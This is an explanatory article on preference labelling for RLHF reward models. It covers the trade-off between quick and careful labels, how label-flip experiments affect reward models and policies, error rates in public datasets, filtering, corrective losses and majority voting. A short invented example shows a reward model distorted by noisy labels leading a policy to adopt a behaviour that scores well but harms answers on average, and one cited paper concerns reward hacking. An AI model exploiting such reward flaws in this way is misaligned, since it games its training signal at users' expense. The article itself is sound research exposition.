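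The project is good evidence that researchers can teach a few dozen contractors to judge Reddit summaries the way the researchers do. It provides very little evidence on whether to buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones, because OpenAI never trained a second reward model on quick labels that cost the same amount. Quick labelling would have produced far more than 65,000 labels in the same thousands of hours, but nobody knows how good a reward model trained on them would have been.

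*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) includes a small comparison that the 2020 project lacked, in which two groups of annotators judged the same pairs. One group was highly educated in-house annotators who had been through several rounds of specialized training, and the other was outside annotators hired from the general public. Both judged 209 pairs of chatbot answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a pair a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

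Training seldom reversed a choice on those pairs. This is a weak reason to doubt that trained annotators are worth a large premium, because the comparison included neither a third judgment to establish which group was right nor reward models trained on each group's labels.

### The same labelers on whole books

OpenAI soon gave many of the same labelers a harder job. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, to summarize novels. The model summarized short sections of a book, then summarized those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Labelers judged each summary only against the text it summarized, so they didn't need to read the book.

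The labelers again earned an hourly wage and received extensive training. A second labeler often wrote detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first could reply.

Wu and colleagues measured how long a careful label takes. For the short sections, typically around 600 tokens, a labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read the text and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries, or 4 minutes for a single comparison. Usually the team showed three summaries of the same section and asked for all three comparisons. The labeler then read the text only once for three labels, and the average fell to 1.8 minutes per label.

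The saving came with a small loss of information. Someone who ranks summary A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so the three comparisons have only six possible outcomes, while three unrelated comparisons have eight. The three labels therefore carry at most 2.58 bits of information instead of 3. They also cover only one passage instead of three.

Judging summaries of whole books took far more labeler time. For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries. Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. The team estimated that the labeler time needed for 100,000 short tasks would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 books.

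These readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better, compared with 72% for labelers on the Reddit training set. The higher agreement can't be attributed to the 12 hours of reading, because no group judged the same summaries after less reading. The book summaries also came from models of very different sizes and kinds, so many of the choices may have been easy. In addition, the team inferred preferences from ratings on a 7-point scale rather than asking readers to choose between summaries.

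Changing the instructions is cheaper and seems to have corrected the preference for long summaries. Wu and colleagues told labelers to treat each summary's length as a budget and choose the one that used its budget better, and length then had no significant effect on the ratings. The task was different from the Reddit one, so this isn't a clean test, but adding a sentence or two to the instructions costs almost nothing per label.

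The 2019 team had proposed collecting more detailed feedback, but this was less successful. In the book project, labelers highlighted the exact passages where a summary was inaccurate, incoherent or incomplete. The researchers trained a model on these highlights before training it as a reward model, but the extra step didn't improve the reward model. They call the attempt very exploratory and remained keen on the idea.

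Even with experienced labelers, reward modelling worked less well on short book sections than it had on Reddit posts. Wu and colleagues thought they should have started with shorter texts. At later stages, labelers had to judge summaries of the model's own earlier summaries, some of which made little sense. Labelers agreed with each other less often when they found these earlier summaries less coherent.

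## How many quick labels is one careful label worth?

OpenAI never compared its careful labels with quick labels of the same total cost, so its projects don't show how many quick labels one careful label is worth. We can work that out with a short calculation if labelers' errors are random.

### The rule for random error

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer answers that cite a source, and the reference judgments favour the answer with a source in 60% of pairs, 10 percentage points above an even split. If labelers get 20% of pairs wrong at random, they correctly favour that answer in 48% of pairs (80% of 60%) and wrongly favour it in another 8% (20% of the other 40%). The labels therefore favour it in only 56% of pairs, 6 points above an even split.

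An error rate of η always multiplies the lead by 1 − 2η. If one kind of answer wins a share π of pairs in the reference judgments and a share P in the labels, then

P − 0.5 = (1 − 2η) × (π − 0.5).

With η = 0.2 the factor is 0.6. With η = 0.5 it is zero, because the labelers might as well be flipping coins.

More labels can make up for a smaller lead. In a close contest, the sampling error in a share based on n labels is about 50/√n percentage points. With 400 perfect labels it is 2.5 points, so a 10-point lead is four times the sampling error. Measuring a 6-point lead equally well requires a sampling error of 1.5 points, which takes about 1,110 labels, or 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)².

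Accuracy is 1 − η, so 1 − 2η is the same as twice the accuracy minus one. If quick labels have accuracy p and careful labels have accuracy q, one careful label is worth

((2q − 1) / (2p − 1))²

quick labels.

| Accuracy of quick labels | Accuracy of careful labels | Quick labels that one careful label is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 75% | 6.25 |
| 70% | 85% | 3.1 |
| 85% | 95% | 1.65 |

When a quick label takes one minute, raising accuracy from 70% to 85% is worthwhile if a careful label takes less than about three minutes. For an increase from 85% to 95%, the limit is about 1 minute 40 seconds, which leaves little time to look anything up. These limits assume equal hourly pay, and they halve if careful labellers earn twice as much.

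Careful labels are worth most when quick labels are barely better than guessing, but their value is then also very sensitive to the quick labels' exact accuracy. If the quick labels in the middle row are really 65% accurate instead of 70%, one careful label is worth 5.4 of them instead of 3.1. A developer would need a pilot that measures accuracy to within a few points before relying on the formula.

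The formula also helps explain why Stiennon and colleagues found that including low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. A label that is right 65% of the time carries a quarter as much information as one that is right 80% of the time.

### The same square in other fields

Survey researchers sometimes add random errors on purpose. In randomized response, a method from 1965 for asking sensitive questions, each person answers truthfully with probability ρ and otherwise gives a random answer, so no single reply reveals a person's true answer. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) explains that researchers can correct the overall result for the random answers, but the correction increases its variance by a factor of 1/ρ². If the random answers are half yes and half no, ρ equals 1 − 2η, and this is the same rule.

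Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied how many workers must answer the same two-way question to reach a given accuracy. They defined a crowd's quality as the average of (2p − 1)² over its workers, where p is a worker's probability of answering correctly, and proved that the number of labels needed per question is inversely proportional to that quality. They also paid 28 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge which of two colours was closer to a third. This crowd's quality was about 0.175, the same as if every worker had been right 71% of the time.

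Because each worker's score is squared before averaging, a mixed crowd can be better than a uniform one with the same average accuracy. If half the workers are always right and half are guessing, average accuracy is 75% and quality is 0.5. If every worker is right 75% of the time, quality is only 0.25. But the developer benefits from a mixed crowd only by working out who is guessing and giving their labels less weight. Karger and colleagues identified the guessers by comparing workers' answers with one another.

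The result closest to reward modelling comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. They analysed direct preference optimization on labels flipped at a known rate, using a training loss that corrects for the flips. The error in the trained policy is at most proportional to

1/(1 − 2η) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of labels. Keeping this limit constant as η rises requires n to grow as 1/(1 − 2η)². The proof covers only a simplified kind of policy, and it gives an upper limit on the error, so real training may need fewer extra labels than this.

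### Adding the cost of training labelers

The formula compares labels one at a time and leaves out the fixed time spent on recruiting and training. In the invented example from the first section, the quick plan takes 50 hours of setup and one minute per label, while the careful plan takes 250 hours of setup and five minutes per label. If the quick labels are 60% accurate and the careful ones 75%, each careful label is worth 6.25 quick ones.

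| Total budget | Quick labels | Careful labels | What the careful labels are worth in quick labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 hours | 15,000 | 600 | 3,750 |
| 1,000 hours | 57,000 | 9,000 | 56,250 |
| 10,000 hours | 597,000 | 117,000 | 731,250 |

With a budget of 300 hours, setting up the careful plan uses most of the budget, so the quick plan is four times better. With 1,000 hours the plans are almost equal, and with 10,000 hours the careful plan is about 22% better.

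If a careful label is worth k quick ones and takes t times as long, the plans break even at a budget of

B = (k × F_careful − t × F_quick) / (k − t),

where each F is a plan's setup cost. In the example this comes to 1,050 hours. The formula applies only if k is larger than t. If careful labels raise accuracy from 70% to 85% but take five times as long, k is 3.1 and t is 5, so each careful label costs more than it is worth and no project is large enough to justify it. If they take only twice as long, the careful plan wins above about 630 hours.

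Training may also raise accuracy without making each label slower. If 250 hours of setup raises labelers' accuracy from 70% to 85% and they still take one minute per label, the careful plan is better for total budgets above about 350 hours. A large project should therefore usually try training before it pays for more minutes on every pair. This assumes the labelers stay, because the developer must pay to train replacements.

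### Close pairs and clear pairs

The 1/(1 − 2η)² rule is accurate for closely matched outputs, but a fixed error rate does more damage when one output is a clear favourite. Suppose 95% of people would prefer output A, and labellers flip 20% of choices at random. Out of 100 labels, about 23 will go to output B, and 19 of those will be mistakes. That leaves only 4 genuine votes for B, which the reward model relies on to learn how far apart the two outputs are.

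Statisticians measure this loss with Fisher information, which describes how precisely one observation pins down an unknown quantity, here the difference between two scores. If a label carries half as much information, the developer needs twice as many labels for the same precision. Let σ be the probability, according to the Bradley–Terry model, that a person prefers A. Chowdhury and colleagues write the probability that a noisy label favours A as P = η + (1 − 2η)σ, and it follows that the label's information is

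(1 − 2η)² × [σ(1 − σ)]² / (P(1 − P)).

Without errors, this reduces to σ(1 − σ). With η = 0.2, a label on an evenly matched pair carries 36% as much information as an error-free label, as the simple rule predicts. This falls to about 10% for a pair where error-free labels would favour one option 95% of the time.

Real labelers probably make fewer mistakes on clear pairs. In 2020, labelers agreed with the researchers more often on easy pairs than on hard ones. The reliability formula from the first section, σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))), also gives fewer mistakes on clear pairs. The table below compares the two assumptions for quick labels that are 70% accurate and careful labels that are 85% accurate. In the last column, β is 0.4 for quick labels and 0.7 for careful ones, which makes the two assumptions agree on even pairs.

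| Share of people who prefer the favourite | Worth of a careful label if errors are equally common on all pairs | Worth of a careful label if errors are mostly on close pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.1 quick labels | 3.1 quick labels |
| 73% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 1.7 |

Real labelers both misjudge close pairs and occasionally click the wrong button on easy ones, so the true exchange rate on clear pairs is probably somewhere between the two columns. Clear pairs also count for less in the total, because their labels carry little information even without errors. For a typical mixture of pairs, three quick labels to one careful label is still a reasonable estimate at these accuracies.

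A reward model with rough scores will still pick the best output when that output is far ahead, so a developer also doesn't need to measure large gaps very precisely. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper limit on the quality lost when a system picks the output that an imperfect reward model scores highest. With no assumption about how clear people's preferences are, this limit shrinks only as the cube root of the reward model's squared error, so halving the limit takes an eightfold reduction in squared error. If the best output nearly always wins by a clear margin, halving the squared error is almost enough to halve the limit.

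### What does doubling the data buy?

Besides the exchange rate between careful and quick labels, a developer needs to know how much extra quick labels improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which is three doublings, therefore added only about 3.3 points.

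Replacing every 70% label with an 85% label is roughly like having 3.1 times as much data. That is 1.6 doublings, which adds about 1.8 points of reward model accuracy, the same gain as doubling the size of the model. If the careful labels take twice as long, the developer can afford only half as many, and the gain falls to about 0.7 points. A developer who misjudges how many quick labels a careful one is worth by a factor of two will lose about one point. The estimated gain per doubling comes from one project with one standard of labelling, and it might be different for much noisier labels. But if errors are random, choosing the wrong plan is seldom disastrous.

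Newer studies mostly find the same slow, steady improvement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) covers the widest range of data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labelers, and smaller reward models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. Each smaller model then selected the response it scored highest from as many as 8,192 responses to a prompt, and the large model scored that selection. The improvement over an average response grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much as doubling from 600 to 1,200. A plain logarithm, on which every doubling adds the same amount, fitted almost as well.

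Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth by comparing the task to picking the best of many random draws. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 responses is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, so in their simplified model even perfect labels can't do better than this curve. The curve still fitted, though slightly less well, when the team added enough noise to change 33.6% of the labels. However, all these labels came from a model, and the team leaves human preferences to future work.

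*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also offers evidence from people's own choices. Its predictions kept improving as the researchers added votes, up to 1.5 million, from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The system isn't a standard reward model, though, because it reads only the prompt and predicts which of 130 chatbots will give the better answer.

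Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained ordinary reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. More data steadily helped the models catch answers that contained planted factual errors or were off-topic. It also helped on questions with a correct answer, mostly for the larger models, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Results on tests of subjective preference showed no trend as the data grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that their models became more neutral about style during training, while some of the subjective tests reward longer or richer answers.

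The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Frick's team trained and tested its system on the same kind of votes, while Wang's team trained on forum votes and tested on other people's judgments of chatbots. More labels help a reward model predict the preferences of the people who supplied them, but may do little to help it predict anyone else's.

Improvement can also stop early. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge model compares outputs using a written list of criteria for each prompt. It improved markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples and then levelled off, even with 20,000. The paper attributes this to the criteria, which already provide much of the guidance the judge needs and so leave it little to learn. On such a plateau, extra quick labels add almost nothing, and nor does care that only removes random errors, since it has the same effect as adding labels.

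So the pattern from 2020 broadly holds where the test has clear answers or resembles the training data. But the evidence doesn't support promising a developer one more point of accuracy for every doubling of the training data.

### When the exchange rate breaks down

These calculations all assume that labelers' errors are independent. If quick labelers share an error, such as the 2019 labelers' apparent preference for copied sentences, no number of quick labels can replace a careful label that avoids it. Measured accuracy doesn't show whether errors are shared, because a labeler who is right 70% of the time may make random mistakes or may get the same 30% of pairs wrong as everyone else.

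The calculations also assume that the developer never runs out of pairs. This is nearly true for general chat, since a language model can write new outputs for almost nothing. It is less true of a specialist project with, say, a few thousand real questions from doctors. More outputs for the same question often resemble the earlier ones, so labelling them adds less than labelling outputs for a new question. Once the useful pairs run out, the developer can spend the rest of its quick-label budget only on relabelling old pairs, and each extra label on an old pair may improve the reward model less than a label on a new one.

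## How much random labelling error can a reward model absorb?

Researchers can test the effect of random errors by flipping some of the labels in a preference dataset and training a reward model on the result. By the (1 − 2η)² rule, flipping 10% of the labels should do as much damage as discarding 36% of the data, flipping 30% as much as discarding 84%, and flipping 45% as much as discarding 99%. These figures don't depend on how many labels were already wrong, because the old and new errors each multiply the signal by their own factor of 1 − 2η.

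### Accuracy falls slowly at first

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of crowd workers' choices between chatbot replies, LMSYS contains votes from Chatbot Arena, UltraFeedback has labels from an AI judge, and SafeRLHF covers safety. They trained four reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives each model's accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, as a percentage of its best accuracy on the same dataset.

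| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues are too generous when they write that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, because random guessing already scores 50%. If a reward model scores 70% without flips, keeping 95% of that accuracy leaves it at 66.5%, which is still useful. Keeping 79% leaves it at about 55%, which means it has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

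The results on SafeRLHF fit the rule. Reward models needed at least half of that dataset to reach 95% of their full accuracy. Under the rule, flipping 30% of the labels is equivalent to losing 84% of the data, so it should push the models below 95%, and it did. The rule is too optimistic on HH-RLHF, where 10–25% of the data was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, yet every model fell below that level with 30% of the labels flipped.

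The team also tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. Accuracy on its chat and safety questions hardly changed until they flipped 40% of the labels.

### The right order with the wrong distances

Accuracy held up as the share of flipped labels rose, but the models became less confident. Their predicted probability that the better response would win moved towards 50%.

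Both can happen at once because accuracy depends only on which output gets the higher score. Flipping a random fraction η of the labels changes the better output's share from σ to η + (1 − 2η)σ, which stays above 50% as long as η is below 50%. The table shows what a reward model would learn if it perfectly fitted labels with 30% flipped.

| Score difference without errors | Share of labels for the better output without errors | Share after 30% flips | Score difference after 30% flips |
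| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 0.83 |

However much better one output is, it can't win more than 70% of these labels, so the score difference can't exceed 0.85.

The size of these differences matters in policy training because training raises the average score of the policy's responses. If every difference shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. But large differences shrink the most, so a disastrous response may score only slightly lower than one with a small flaw.

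In an invented example, a policy can learn to add exact dates to its answers. The date is right three times in four, which improves the answer by 1 point, and wrong otherwise, which makes it 5 points worse. Adding dates therefore lowers the score by half a point on average (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5), so training on error-free scores discourages it. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the reward model adds only 0.37 for a right date and subtracts only 0.83 for a wrong one. The average effect becomes +0.07, so training encourages adding dates. An accuracy test would not detect this problem, because the reward model still ranks every pair correctly.

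Some loss of confidence is useful, though. Flipping 30% of the training labels cut the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results) of a model trained on UltraFeedback from 0.183 to 0.086 on RewardBench, because the original model was overconfident. But calibration error is a poor target on its own, since a model that predicted 50% for every comparison would score perfectly.

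### Newer reward models

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupted labels in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate on a seven-point scale how much better one response is than another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B using a method that learns from both the direction and strength of each preference.

They replaced labels with random ones, which weakens the signal less than flipping the same number would. A random point on the seven-point scale has a 3/7 chance of reversing the original preference, a 3/7 chance of keeping its direction and a 1/7 chance of being a tie. Replacing 25% of labels therefore reverses about 11% of all labels and weakens the signal as much as flipping 12.5% would.

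| Labels replaced | Equivalent share of flips | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| All | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

RM-Bench is a second benchmark, and in some of its questions the worse response is longer and better formatted. The overall pattern matches the 2024 results. With three quarters of its labels replaced, the model kept nearly two thirds of its advantage over a coin flip on RewardBench.

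Small differences in the table mean little. In the reasoning category of RewardBench, the score fell from 80% to 62% with half the labels replaced, then rose to 72% with three quarters replaced, a rise that the extra errors can hardly have caused.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels one step up or down the scale. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%. One step can turn "slightly better" into a tie but can't reverse a preference. Labelers who spend a long time deciding whether a response is "better" or "much better" are probably wasting time, at least with this training method.

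Changing the reward model can also make it more tolerant of errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) flipped 10–40% of the labels on 40,000 pairs and trained a 2-billion-parameter model. Their method builds each score from a list of features and pushes most of the features' weights towards zero, so that the model relies on fewer accidental patterns. With 40% of labels flipped, it did about as well as a standard reward model with 10–20% flipped. By the (1 − 2η)² rule, a standard model with 40% flipped would need roughly nine to sixteen times as many labels to do as well.

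That estimate probably wouldn't hold for a stronger reward model. The standard model in this comparison scored only 64.5% on RewardBench even without flipped labels. When Duan and colleagues applied their method to a reward model that already scored 93.1%, using better data and no added errors, its score rose by only half a point.

### What happens to the policy?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the performance of the policy itself on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's prompts for helpful chatbot replies. A reward model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human labelers, so its choices were correct by definition. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of these choices, then used direct preference optimization to train a policy with 770 million parameters. They reported a win rate, the share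 of test prompts on which the 11-billion-parameter model scored the trained policy's output above the starting policy's.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the trained policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy still won more than half the time, but with 50% wrong it was worse than the policy it started from.

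This pattern fits the rule, under which the first 10% of flips removes about a third of the data's value, and going from 30% to 40% removes three quarters of what was left. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as showing that 10% more flips can lower the win rate by 30%, but that applies only to labels that are already close to worthless. For a developer whose labellers are right 80% of the time, the experiment's result is fairly reassuring.

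Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so this experiment can't show whether a reward model's accuracy reliably predicts problems in the policy. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models on SafeRLHF with 20% of labels flipped, then used them to train two policies with 7 billion parameters each. An AI judge counted the policies' safe responses to prompts designed to get harmful ones.

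With standard reward modelling, one policy responded safely 73%, 22% and 66% of the time on three benchmarks. With the team's own error-resistant method, these rates rose to 75%, 27% and 68%. The other policy gained between 1 and 4 points. The same method had clearly improved the reward models, raising the share of variation they explained in the test labels from 64% to 77%, but it improved the policies only modestly. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the original labels, so it doesn't measure how much damage the flips did.

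### Real errors cluster

All of these experiments except Gao's rely mainly on errors that are equally likely on every pair. Xu and colleagues call that assumption ungrounded. In their model, the chance of a flipped label depends on how long the two responses are, how predictable their wording is to a language model, and how far apart their scores are. For example, long, dense responses tire labelers, which makes errors more likely.

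An average error rate is misleading when errors cluster on certain pairs. Suppose labellers are wrong on 20% of pairs overall, but on 45% of the hardest fifth and about 14% of the rest. If the errors were spread evenly, the developer would need 2.8 times as many labels as with perfect labelling. At a 45% error rate, the hard pairs need 100 times as many. The problem would hardly affect scores on a benchmark made up mostly of easy pairs. On some pairs the error rate may pass 50%, and then more labels make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference.

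Gao and colleagues seem to contradict this. They compared uniform flips with two kinds of error that fall mostly on pairs with similar scores, and at the same average error rate all three did about the same harm. But a pair can be hard to label for two reasons. The two outputs may be almost equally good, in which case a wrong choice does little harm. Or one may be far better in a way that is difficult to see, as when the other is a program with a bug that appears only when someone runs it. Gao's simulated labellers made most of their mistakes on nearly equal outputs and very few when one output was far better. A hurried person could easily miss the bug, so uniform flips and Gao's alternatives are both mild tests of labelling error.

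### How many labels are wrong in public datasets?

To place a dataset on these curves, a developer needs to know its error rate before any added flips. Pan and colleagues estimated that rate for five datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
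| SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (votes on Reddit answers) | People | 47.8% |

The 39% figure for HH-RLHF shouldn't be read as an error rate. The analysis covers 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons, so it apparently classified each response separately as chosen or rejected. This can't be done reliably without the other response in the comparison. A response that is better than 70% of the alternatives will still lose 30% of its comparisons, and a model that scores it alone will treat each of those losses as a mistake. Averaged over all responses, even a model with a perfect measure of each one's quality would contradict 25% of correct labels. Cleanlab flags only some of the labels that the model contradicts, but many of the flagged labels may be right.

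The low figures are no more reliable. AI judges tend to be consistent, which makes their labels easy to predict. If a judge always picked the longer response, a model could learn that pattern and Cleanlab would flag almost nothing.

Other methods give lower estimates of the error rate in HH-RLHF. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the dataset and averaged their scores. For about 25% of pairs, the average score was higher for the response the labeler had rejected, even though the models had trained on those labels. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that its researchers agreed with its crowd workers about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be wrong about 25% of the time.

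When a model's prediction differs from a label, the prediction may be wrong. The model learned from the other labels, so its predictions will tend to differ from the choices of people with minority tastes, however carefully they chose. Its predictions will also differ from the label of someone who ran a program and found a bug, if everyone else judged the code by its appearance.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set and compared the results with the scores from their ten reward models. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly supported it, 54.4% of the pairs where they were neutral, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs where they most strongly contradicted it. This is good evidence that the labels the models most strongly contradict are mostly errors. It's weaker evidence than a check by careful people, because GPT-4 and the reward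 models may share biases.

### Does removing suspect labels help?

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by how strongly their ten models' average scores supported each label, divided the pairs into ten groups, and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the two lowest groups, 20% of the data, did worse than chance. Those trained on the next 20% performed at about chance. In one of these ambiguous pairs, the two responses to a request for an outdoor running routine are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

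The 2020 summarization team, by contrast, found that its reward model did slightly better with the low-confidence labels left in. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments filtered out very different labels.

| Experiment | Which labels were suspect | How often they were right | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Those with low labeler confidence | Probably well over half the time | Removing them didn't help |
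| Wang and colleagues | Those that ten reward models opposed | 16% in the most extreme group, according to GPT-4 | Training on them alone was worse than chance |
| Gao and colleagues, uniform flips | Those on pairs with similar scores | As often as the rest | Removing them didn't help |
| Gao and colleagues, errors on close pairs | Those on pairs with similar scores | Less often than the rest | Removing them helped |

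Removing a small share of suspect labels should help if their accuracy is less than halfway between 50% and the accuracy of the other labels. When the others are 80% accurate, the threshold is 65%. Removing a share f of the labels shrinks the dataset by that share. If the suspects have a signal (1 − 2η) of t and the rest have a signal of s, removal also raises the average signal from s − f(s − t) to s. Because the value of a dataset grows with the square of its signal, the gain outweighs the loss when t is less than half of s.

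Suppose a fifth of the labels are suspect and 65% accurate, while the rest are 80% accurate. Removing the suspect labels changes the dataset's value by about 1%, which is close to what OpenAI found. If that fifth is only 20% accurate and the rest are 89% accurate, removing it nearly doubles the dataset's value. Differences in how teams identify suspect labels, and in how often those labels are wrong, can therefore explain most of the dispute.

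Dataset size has a much smaller effect. At the rate OpenAI measured in 2020, discarding a fifth of the data lowers reward model accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. When errors fell on close pairs, Gao's team got better results even after removing over half of its pairs. Filtering made results worse only when it was extreme.

However, Gao's positive result probably overstates how well filtering would work in practice, because the filter used the scores of the same 11-billion-parameter model that defined the correct labels and judged the final policy. A real developer has no such model and would have to filter with an imperfect reward model trained on the suspect labels.

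Pan and colleagues' method ignores labels that conflict with those on similar outputs. It worked even against mostly uniform flips, where Gao's filter failed. Gao's filter checked only whether two outputs had similar scores, so it couldn't detect a flipped label on a pair where one output was clearly better. With 20% flips in HelpSteer, Pan's method explained 31% of the variation in the test labels, compared with 9% for standard training. The gain on UltraFeedback was much smaller, from 40% to 46%. The method's weakness is that it will also ignore labels from a careful labeler who notices what others missed, because those labels conflict with the ones on similar outputs too.

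### Changing the loss or flipping the label

A developer can also keep every label and change the training loss. Label smoothing treats each label as slightly uncertain:

loss = (1 − α) × loss(label) + α × loss(reversed label),

where α might be 0.1. This is the same loss that a developer would get on average by flipping 10% of the labels at random. Smoothing therefore shrinks score differences further and can't recover what labelling errors have hidden. It is useful for stopping a reward model from becoming too confident. Wang and colleagues found that it helped considerably when they trained only on the clearest 10% of pairs, where a standard model quickly fitted every label by learning superficial patterns. In the experiments by Duan and colleagues without added flips, smoothing changed RewardBench scores by anything from −3.4 to +2.4 points.

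The correction that Chowdhury and colleagues analysed does the opposite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

loss = [(1 − η) × loss(label) − η × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2η).

It subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels, which restores the score differences. Xu and colleagues use a third loss, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart when the assumed error rate is 20%.

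| Loss | Push when the model gives the label a 5% chance | Push when it gives the label a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Chowdhury's correction | 1.28 | 0.38 |
| Xu's loss | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A negative push moves the scores back together. Xu's loss largely ignores a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction, which is sensible if the label is a slip but wasteful if it is the one careful judgment in the batch. Chowdhury's correction pushes hardest on those labels and needs a good estimate of η. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that 5–20% covers most real data, but even the lower estimates for HH-RLHF are above that range. These losses add no information, so they can't replace the extra labels that random errors make necessary.

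Flipping suspect labels can improve a reward model further. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in their two worst groups, reward models trained on those groups improved markedly. Flipping a group of labels that is 16% accurate makes it 84% accurate, without any new labelling. The benefit shrinks quickly for groups with fewer wrong labels, and each correct label flipped becomes a new error. Before flipping anything, a developer can have people carefully relabel a random sample of 200 suspect labels, which is enough to estimate the share that are wrong to within about 7 percentage points.

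## Is it better to label each pair once or several times?

A developer can buy three labels for every pair from the start and take a majority vote, rather than asking someone else only when a label looks suspicious. The same budget then covers only a third as many pairs.

### What a vote of three achieves

Suppose every labeler is right with probability p and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three labelers are, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together that makes

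accuracy of the majority = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

If each of three labelers is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the labelers are guessing, and it makes the labels worse if they are right less than half the time. A vote can also be less accurate than the best labeler alone. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) works out when three labelers of unequal ability should vote. By its formula, labelers who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time produce a majority that is right 78.8% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask only the best one.

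Stiennon and colleagues tried taking a majority vote on the training pairs that enough people had labelled. A single labeller's choice matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers matched it 77% of the time.

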